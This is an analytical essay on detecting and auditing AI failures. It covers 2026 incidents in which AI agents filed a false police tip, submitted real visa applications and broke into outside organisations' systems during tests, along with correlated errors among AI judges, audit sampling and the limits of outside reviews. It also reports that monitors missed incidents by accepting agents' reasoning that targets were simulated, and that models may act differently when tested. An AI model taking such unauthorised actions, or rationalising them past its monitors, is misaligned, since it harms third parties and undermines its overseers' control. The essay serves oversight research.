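On 18 July, the day before OpenAI's decisive alert, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filed a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police website that collects tips, it filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about the case.

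The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached an investigator. This prevented harm, but it also gave the police no reason to ask where the tip came from. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The company notified the police nine days after that, on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* also reports. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

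*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar error. In May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form submitted 20 visa applications to the real State Department website. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that, according to the White House, Anthropic discovered its incidents involving government systems in late September. If anyone had noticed the May applications at the time, the company could have prevented the August ones.

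Anthropic ran these tests itself and could have checked what its models were doing at any time. A weekly check of the forms they submitted would have cut the 72 days to seven or fewer, if the reviewer recognised the tip as false. Searching later is less reliable, since Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity test transcripts missed a January break-in, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

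Anthropic also didn't notice a flaw in the controls around its models until someone outside the company reported it. A few contractors had exploited the flaw to use models beyond their assigned work, and they kept that access for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving the report in April.

### Speed, unheeded warnings and missing checks

The table compares these cases with the 2010 Flash Crash. "Detected" means when someone with the power to act, or an automatic stop, responded to the problem. Dates without a year are in 2026.

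| Case | First occurrence | First warning | Detected | Activity ended | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | 6 May 2010, 2:32 p.m. | Prices already falling | 2:45:28 p.m., by software | About 3 p.m. | US regulators' staff |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | Late May | 19 July | 13 July | OpenAI |
| False police tip | 18 July | None reported | 28 September | 18 July | Hindustan Times |
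| Visa applications | May | None reported | Late September | August | Hoefer; NDTV Profit |
| Contractors' access to models | Several weeks before detection | Outside tip, April | April | Same day | The Next Web |

Only the Flash Crash moved too fast for people to respond. The delay before the Hugging Face intrusion came mainly from warnings that OpenAI did not act on or did not understand. A response within a day would have been fast enough in late May or on 27 June, but stopping the test would not have been enough. OpenAI stopped the agents' activity on 5 July, and they got out again one day after the tests resumed because the people making the repairs did not know what another team had seen in May. Speed mattered once the intrusion had begun, and the alert on 19 July came too late to prevent any of it.

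Anthropic took so long to find the police tip and the visa applications because nobody looked at the evidence, not because anyone ignored a warning. An agent can fill in a form quickly, but speed doesn't explain the delay, since the evidence remained available for months. The contractors' access lasted for weeks for much the same reason. Anthropic's 90-minute response suggests that it could have ended the access much sooner if it had known.

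In three of the four cases from 2026, the harmful activity ended before the developer detected it. A faster rollback would not have helped Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police. Earlier detection would have helped mainly by preventing later errors, such as the visa applications in August.

All four cases were also easier to detect than many failures in ordinary use would be. The developer controlled the models and could examine its own records, whereas the evidence of the refund error was scattered across 4,000 competing shops. None of these failures spread from one company's agents to another's. If one did, each company could stop only its own agents, and a fault that doubles every six hours could double 32 times in a delay like the eight days before OpenAI's alert.

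## Do different AI systems make the same errors?

The AI incidents of 2026 each began inside one company's systems, but systems from different companies can also fail together, without any contact, if they make the same mistakes. Replacing the faulty refund model with a rival's does not help a shop if the rival's model also counts the 30 days from the order date. Using the rival's model to check the first model's refusals does not help either, because it will approve the mistaken ones.

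### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose five reviewers check the same decisions and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all miss the same faults, the chance is 1 in 10, and the last four reviewers catch nothing the first one missed.

Even a small overlap in what reviewers miss can let many more faults through. If five reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, about one fault in 100,000 gets past all of them. Now suppose 2% of faults are undetectable to all five, and each reviewer still misses 10% overall, with the remaining misses independent. About one fault in 50 then gets past all of them, which is 2,000 times as many.

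The usual measure of overlap is the correlation *r* between two systems' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the systems always go wrong on the same cases. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent systems a group of *n* is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, averaging divides the variance only by the effective number of independent systems, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Ten systems with *r* = 0.5 therefore reduce variance only as much as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent systems would. Adding more systems barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

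The formula gives the amount of information in a set of votes, not the chance that every reviewer misses a fault. If two reviewers each miss a share *p* of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10% and *r* is 0.5, that chance is 5.5%, so the second reviewer misses more than half of the faults the first one missed.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

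*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer in two public collections of exam results. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the second covered 349 models and 12,032 harder questions. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the first collection, where each question had three wrong answers, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

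Models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy had a larger effect. In the first collection, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. Agreement was more than 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Models from different companies can also share errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A business that switched from one to the other would have kept almost all of its errors.

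These agreement rates could arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each get 20% of questions wrong, missing 1% of the easy half and 39% of the hard half. They will both be wrong on 7.6% of questions, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent, and their errors will have a correlation of 0.23.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two collections with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. Most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of AI models looked slightly less alike than independent models would.

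But Jo and colleagues also showed that this correction can hide real similarity. OpenAI's models probably share designs and training data, yet they seemed independent when the researchers analysed them alone. Their similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. If every model in a group fails on a question because of a shared weakness, the method treats the question as hard. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They could not determine whether the models in the first collection were truly alike. In the second, models clustered by developer, which the researchers took as evidence of some real similarity.

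The reason reviewers miss a fault matters less to an overseer than to a theorist, because the fault goes uncaught either way. It does affect the remedy, though. If a case is hard for everyone, no reviewer will help much, but if it is hard only for language models, a person or an ordinary program might catch the fault easily.

### AI systems as judges of one another

Developers often use language models to grade the work of other models, and companies use them to check decisions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade 39 models' answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. They measured similarity as

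κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked a small model from the same family 71% correct and a model from Meta 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the exam, Meta's model scored higher, 51% to 41%. This bias probably arises because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would give the same answer itself. Across 130 models, the researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they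 came from different developers.

A panel of AI judges corrects fewer errors when its members make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 cases, each labelled by 100 people. A majority vote of the models matched the most common human label 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model. If the models had erred independently, it would have matched about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong in 51 cases, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

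Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, and it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, and no more than about a third in any follow-up test. Kohli deliberately included many cases on which people were divided, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. Frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's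 Gemini models, so using different providers did not make errors more independent. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the result on this test.

Mixing judges from different companies helped more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product data for online shops. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, but unlike Kohli's panel, they clearly did better together than any one of them did alone.

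### What AI reviewers miss

Every question in the exams had a known answer, but checking real work also requires noticing that something is wrong. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested the programming tools OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on instruction files, which tell AI agents how to work on a software project. It compared the tools' comments with concerns that human reviewers had raised about the same files.

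The tools found 5% to 7% of the concerns that they could check against facts, such as outdated information. The best tool found 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all. The files' authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed and 55% of those that the tools caught, so the missed concerns were not trivial. The comparison doesn't count problems that the tools found and people overlooked, so it understates the tools' usefulness. But it suggests that three AI reviewers together can miss nearly as much as one does alone.

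A model can sometimes recognise its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 programs that the same models had written, each with a proven security flaw. The models recognised the flaw in 70 of them (79%), so they could detect most of these flaws on review but had not avoided them while writing. Because every program was flawed, the experiment did not measure how often a model would raise a false alarm about sound code.

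The two results are compatible because a second look helps when the first error was a slip, and much less when the model lacks the knowledge or judgement to detect the problem. If the refund model usually counts the 30 days from delivery but sometimes slips, a second copy would catch many wrong refusals. If the update trained it to count from the order date, a second copy would confirm every one.

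Nobody has yet measured this difference well in ordinary software work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes an experiment that would plant known faults in code and compare reviewers that use the same model, a related model and an independent one. Public records rarely show which model a programming product runs on, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the same model wrote and reviewed the code.

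### Choosing a reviewer that errs differently

Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of strong and weak models. Leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, which limits their value as a cheap source of independent review.

Suppose a leading model makes 100 decisions, 8 of them wrong, and staff recheck each decision on which a second model disagrees. The averages reported by Hossain and colleagues imply roughly these results:

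| Second model | Wrong decisions it flags | Correct decisions it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 3 of 8 | 3 of 92 |
| A small open-weight model | 4 of 8 | 30 of 92 |

The small model catches slightly more errors, but staff have to recheck five times as many decisions. The extra checking is worthwhile when an error is very costly, but hardly ever for a $40 refund. In majority votes, adding small models to the three leading ones gave the best accuracy on a set of safety questions, but the leading models did better by themselves on the general set.

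*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared two ways of predicting which models will fail together. Both used about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The first measured how far the models' answers differed in meaning. The second used file compression. Two texts that take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately share patterns of wording and order. The paper corrected this second measure for how often each character appeared.

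Tieman and Markou then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Difference in meaning did not predict shared errors, as the most and least similar pairs both scored 0.14. With the compression measure, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. A company could therefore screen possible reviewers using ordinary answers, without an answer key. But the link is modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. They did not test whether choosing reviewers this way catches more faults.

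Training several models on the same data is another way to get variety, but whether it works depends on the source of the error. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish errors due to random choices during training from errors due to gaps in the data. If an error is due to random choices, a developer can train again on the same data with new ones. For a class of stable training methods, the chance that every version fails on a given case then shrinks exponentially with the number of versions.

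Gaps in the training data affect every version. Suppose one order in 10,000 arrives in two parcels, and the returns policy treats such orders differently. A training set of 10,000 orders has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and every model trained on it may get them wrong. With 50,000 orders, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can reduce this kind of failure.

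The most independent reviewer may be ordinary software rather than an AI model. A few lines of code can count the days since delivery and flag any refusal inside the 30-day limit. This works only for rules that someone can write down exactly, so it can't check most of the judgement calls that the AI reviewers missed.

### Do people pick up the errors of AI systems?

People can be independent reviewers too, unless they form their opinions by asking the same models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, a Claude model and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, the three models were equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. All three overestimated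 how often the answer would be yes.

Spiro then compared human forecasts made before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those made from February 2023 onwards, using 179 questions that were open at the launch. The forecasts had moved in the models' direction, but Spiro found that movement towards the true outcome explained the shift. The models' separate influence was too small to distinguish from zero.

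This is weak evidence that people don't pick up the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. It also covered an early period when far fewer people consulted AI. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled and were much more accurate than all three models, so they had little reason to copy the models. A shop employee who approves an agent's refusals all day is more likely to defer to the agent.

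Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' errors followed much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors did later. The comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests that the models learned some of their biases from human writing. If so, a human reviewer may share a model's error without having used the model.

### One algorithm for everyone

Shared errors can do harm even if no system breaks down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

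Suppose the three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own list puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a firm can expect to hire someone of this average value:

| | Rival uses its own list | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own list | 62.1 | 61.4 |
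| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 61.8, less than the 62.1 each would get if neither did. If both firms use the same list, the second to choose takes the next name on it. A second firm with its own list would judge independently and might correct the first firm's mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own judgment, that each firm does better to use even though both end up worse off.

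Critics of the theory stress that the loss in the example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that a shared algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms can limit the damage by looking for information their rivals lack. They also question whether firms would make independent errors without the algorithm, since human recruiters share biases too.

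A single hiring algorithm may not shut out more people than several different ones would, partly because the number of jobs is fixed. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however firms rank them. This argument is sound for hiring but doesn't apply to refunds, because their number isn't fixed. If 4,000 shops use AI systems with the same fault, they can refuse every customer whose parcel came late.

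Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked independently at random, though some of that 20% may have been poor fits for the job. When each firm instead had one job to fill, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model. The firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a leading developer, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the errors they shared.

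Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared system may never receive evidence of its mistakes. A recruiting platform that wrongly ranks someone low will stop recommending them, so it gets no evidence that they would have done well. If firms used separate systems, another firm might hire the person and find out. Their simulations support this objection, because groups that learned separately were more likely, taken together, to identify the best option. An AI system's wrongful loan refusals would go undetected in the same way, since nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

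### The benefit of sameness

When many businesses use the same model, a fault only has to be found and repaired once. Hedden and Raghavan make the related point that discrimination is easier to find and remove when a single algorithm's ranking directly determines the outcome.

Suppose each refund model develops one fault that causes one wrong refusal a day at each shop using the model. Each shop has a 1% chance per day of noticing the fault and telling the developer, who repairs it by the end of that day.

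| Different models in use | Shops using each model | Average time to repair | Wrong refusals per fault | Wrong refusals in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 100 days | 100 | 400,000 |
| 40 | 100 | 1.6 days | 158 | 6,300 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 1 day | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Most of the benefit appears well before every shop shares one model. Moving from 40 models to one prevents only about 2,300 refusals and exposes all 4,000 shops to the same failures at the same time, which is the risk underlying Nagaraj and Lee's theorem about fleets that share a model.

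The table applies only if the 40 models have different faults. If they share one, all 4,000 shops fail together and a single repair no longer fixes them all. Each of the 40 developers has to learn of the fault separately, unless the first to find it tells the others. A rollback may not help, because an error that came from shared training data was probably in the earlier versions too.

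## Can audits find errors across many systems?

When thousands of businesses share one model, a single discovery can lead to a repair for all of them. Audits don't depend on a victim complaining, so they could catch a fault that no single business would notice. But an auditor can review only a small part of what the systems do, and the rarer the fault, the more they have to review to find it.

### How many sessions an auditor must read

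Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of its sessions. A randomly chosen session is free of the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such sessions are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this probability to be 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

If one session in 1,000 fails, the auditor needs about 3,000 sessions, and if one in 10,000 fails, the auditor needs about 30,000. For rare faults, the number of sessions needed is close to 3/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of sessions that fail.

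The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the fault is in effect half as common, so *p*/2 replaces *p* and the number of sessions doubles.

| How often the fault occurs | Sessions needed if the auditor recognises every failure | Sessions needed if the auditor recognises half | Reading time for the smaller number, at five minutes each |
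|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (the refund error) | 150 | 300 | 12 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 million | 250,000 hours |

A random sample of 3,000 sessions reveals as much about the failure rate of a model that handles 100 million sessions a day as about one that handles 100,000, so auditing a widely shared model costs very little per business. Finding no failures is less reassuring for the larger model, though. It shows only that the fault probably affects fewer than one session in 1,000, which could still mean almost 100,000 failures a day.

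The sample also has to come from the whole fleet. Suppose a fault appears only at the 40 shops out of 4,000 that use a certain setting, where it affects one session in ten. Across all the shops, one session in 1,000 fails. An auditor who draws 3,000 sessions at random from all the shops has a 95% chance of finding the fault. An auditor who reads 300 sessions at each of ten shops has only a 10% chance, because the ten shops probably don't include any of the 40. Auditing ten shops is much easier to arrange, since each shop owns its records.

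Reading more sessions is often more useful than having a second reviewer read the same ones. If two reviewers each recognise a random half of the failures, together they recognise three quarters, and both would have to read the same 4,000 sessions to find a one-in-1,000 fault. That takes 8,000 readings, while one reviewer alone could get the same result by reading 6,000 sessions. A second reviewer is worth adding when the first would never recognise a certain kind of failure, because reading more sessions would not help.

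### Anthropic's searches of its own records

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. This was a self-review rather than an audit in the strict sense. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which models had entered the systems of outside organisations. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

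The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had a 12% chance of including at least one of them, so Anthropic was right to search the whole set. It still missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts, the written records of what a model did, overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering records for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate.

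The January run was not among the 141,006 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. Statisticians call the list from which a sample is drawn the sampling frame, and the formula for *n* works only for faults inside the frame. Anthropic's frame was found to be incomplete only during preparation for an outside review, a benefit of audits that doesn't depend on what the auditor finds.

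Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from testing and training models. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. A person working full time at one minute per transcript would have needed about 77 years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four is encouraging but is a weak test of the search. A search that caught any given incident only 70% of the time would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, and unfamiliar failures would be harder to find. The scan covered only failures that left signs of internet access, so it would not have caught a model that misread a returns policy. On 28 September, 19 days after publishing this result, Anthropic found the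 false police tip that one of its models had filed in July. The wider search may not have included that run, or Anthropic may have missed it or judged it less serious than a break-in.

Rare failures also tire reviewers. The four incidents involved seven runs, so only about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that Claude reviewed showed a break-in. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in Anthropic's checks on training tasks. Automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. At the end of August, Anthropic said it was tightening its rules for dismissing flags.

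Anthropic tested whether new AI monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the July incidents. They would have missed the one that most worried the company, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems it was attacking were simulated and so found no real harm. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better.

Anthropic's account of the causes also changed. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. By 9 September it had rerun the models from chosen points in the same transcripts, changing the evidence they saw to test whether their behaviour changed. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they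 said they believed. Understanding an incident took more than six weeks, although finding it took only a day.

### What the UK tests show about products

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the same kind of failure in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of those attempts, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and has found no resulting harm.

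| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The differences are less certain than they look. Even if the other five models misbehaved in 6% of runs, they would have a 7% chance of showing no misbehavior in their 44 runs. Agents in some runs also found and used what earlier agents had left online, so the 122 runs provide less evidence than 122 independent runs would.

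To measure the most that the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. By mistake, it also gave some agents instructions that made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside these conditions.

The result proves the behaviour is possible and shows a developer which safeguards matter. Estimating how often it would occur in a product requires two more numbers. Suppose one ordinary session in 100,000 puts an agent in a similar position, with a hard goal and an unauthorised way to reach it, and the product's filters stop nine attempts in ten. With AISI's 21%, the rate would be 0.00001 × 0.21 × 0.1, or about one in 5 million sessions. A product with 10 million sessions a day would have about two such events daily. Only the 21% comes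 from AISI's test, and the other two numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

The test is a better guide to products that run without the filters. For example, Anthropic gives selected partners access to Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and is writing rules for how they should use it. The test is a poor guide to which errors are likely, or how often they occur, when customers use a filtered model to answer emails. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so even a realistic test may give the wrong error rate.

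AISI detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the test itself. AISI has since scanned around 40,000 transcripts from old tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### What outside reviewers may see

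OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its July incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days at the company's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

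OpenAI set the review's scope as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly every transcript came from 7 July or later. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. It therefore describes in detail what the agents did but does not show why OpenAI failed to act on the earlier warnings, which another developer would most need to know to avoid the same delay.

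OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers described the gaps in this access in their draft reports, and in response OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check how complete their transcripts were, the reviewers picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant messages. Anthropic could have done a similar check in July, for example by picking tests at random from its computing records and seeing whether each was in its set of transcripts.

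The review had other limits. The reviewers could not run the main model involved, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. The transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on that model, and the reviewers write that they cannot rule out that it misled them. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. In a footnote to the PDF version, Wijk and colleagues add that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but reviewers are not fully independent if the company can decline to invite them again, even if they take no fee.

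Reviews of Anthropic that METR published in the autumn show how much auditors' access can differ. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic gave METR access to much more of its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

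| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, August | About 1,300 transcripts; interviews with OpenAI staff | Redact non-public information |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact it or veto it; Anthropic did neither |
| METR, November | Internal data; interviews with Anthropic staff | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

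The review with the least access needed no redactions, probably because it contained little secret information. The deeper access did make a difference. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on the same private data, METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

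Readers have to take much of this on trust. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the company under review is then deciding which evidence is too sensitive to publish. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could see the redacted parts without giving them to rivals.

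### Who chooses the target

Research on audits in other fields suggests that the terms of an audit largely determine what it finds. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in areas such as finance, food, medicine and the environment by who chooses the target, how independent the auditor is, what the auditor may see, what standards apply, and what has to happen after the audit. Every system it examined gave auditors some way to see confidential information, but outsiders who study AI products usually have no such access.

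Raji and colleagues also show that even a capable, independent auditor can miss errors it doesn't test for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, had tested face-recognition software regularly for years without comparing results between demographic groups. It started comparing them after *Gender Shades*, an audit by outside researchers, raised the issue, and found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

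An average can hide a difference of that size. Suppose a system misidentifies one person in 10,000 from a group that makes up 90% of the test, and one in 100 from the other 10%. The overall rate is about one in 900. An auditor could test a million people and measure that rate almost perfectly without learning that the smaller group accounts for nearly all the errors. Sampling and reporting each group separately would reveal this, but someone first has to think of the right groups.

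Epic's sepsis model shows that errors in a widely used system can go unreported until someone outside the company tests it. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model before independent researchers published a large test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared its scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. The test found a rate of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

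The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or two thirds, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

A small sample would have been enough to find this fault. A hospital that checked 100 patients with sepsis would have expected about 67 misses, give or take nine. The researchers already had the model's scores and the patients' records because their own hospital used the model. Any other hospital using it could have run the same test, but would have had to pay for a test that benefited all of them.

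Correction was also slow. Wong and colleagues used patient records ending in October 2019 and published their paper in June 2021. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, made it rely less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City tried to stop AI systems from going unchecked by making audits compulsory. Since July 2023, it has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and they have published a summary of the audit. They must also tell applicants that they use it.

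The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require an employer to stop using software with a low one. The city's rules also let auditors pool records from several employers that use the same software. This gives a larger sample, but it can hide a problem at one employer.

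For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to software that plays a large enough part in employment decisions, and each employer judges whether its own software does. Outsiders can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rules. An employer could also have had an audit done, disliked the result, stopped using the software and published nothing, in which case the audit would have worked without outsiders knowing.

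A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for the law had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. Applicants rejected by the software usually have no way of knowing that it was involved, let alone that an audit is missing.

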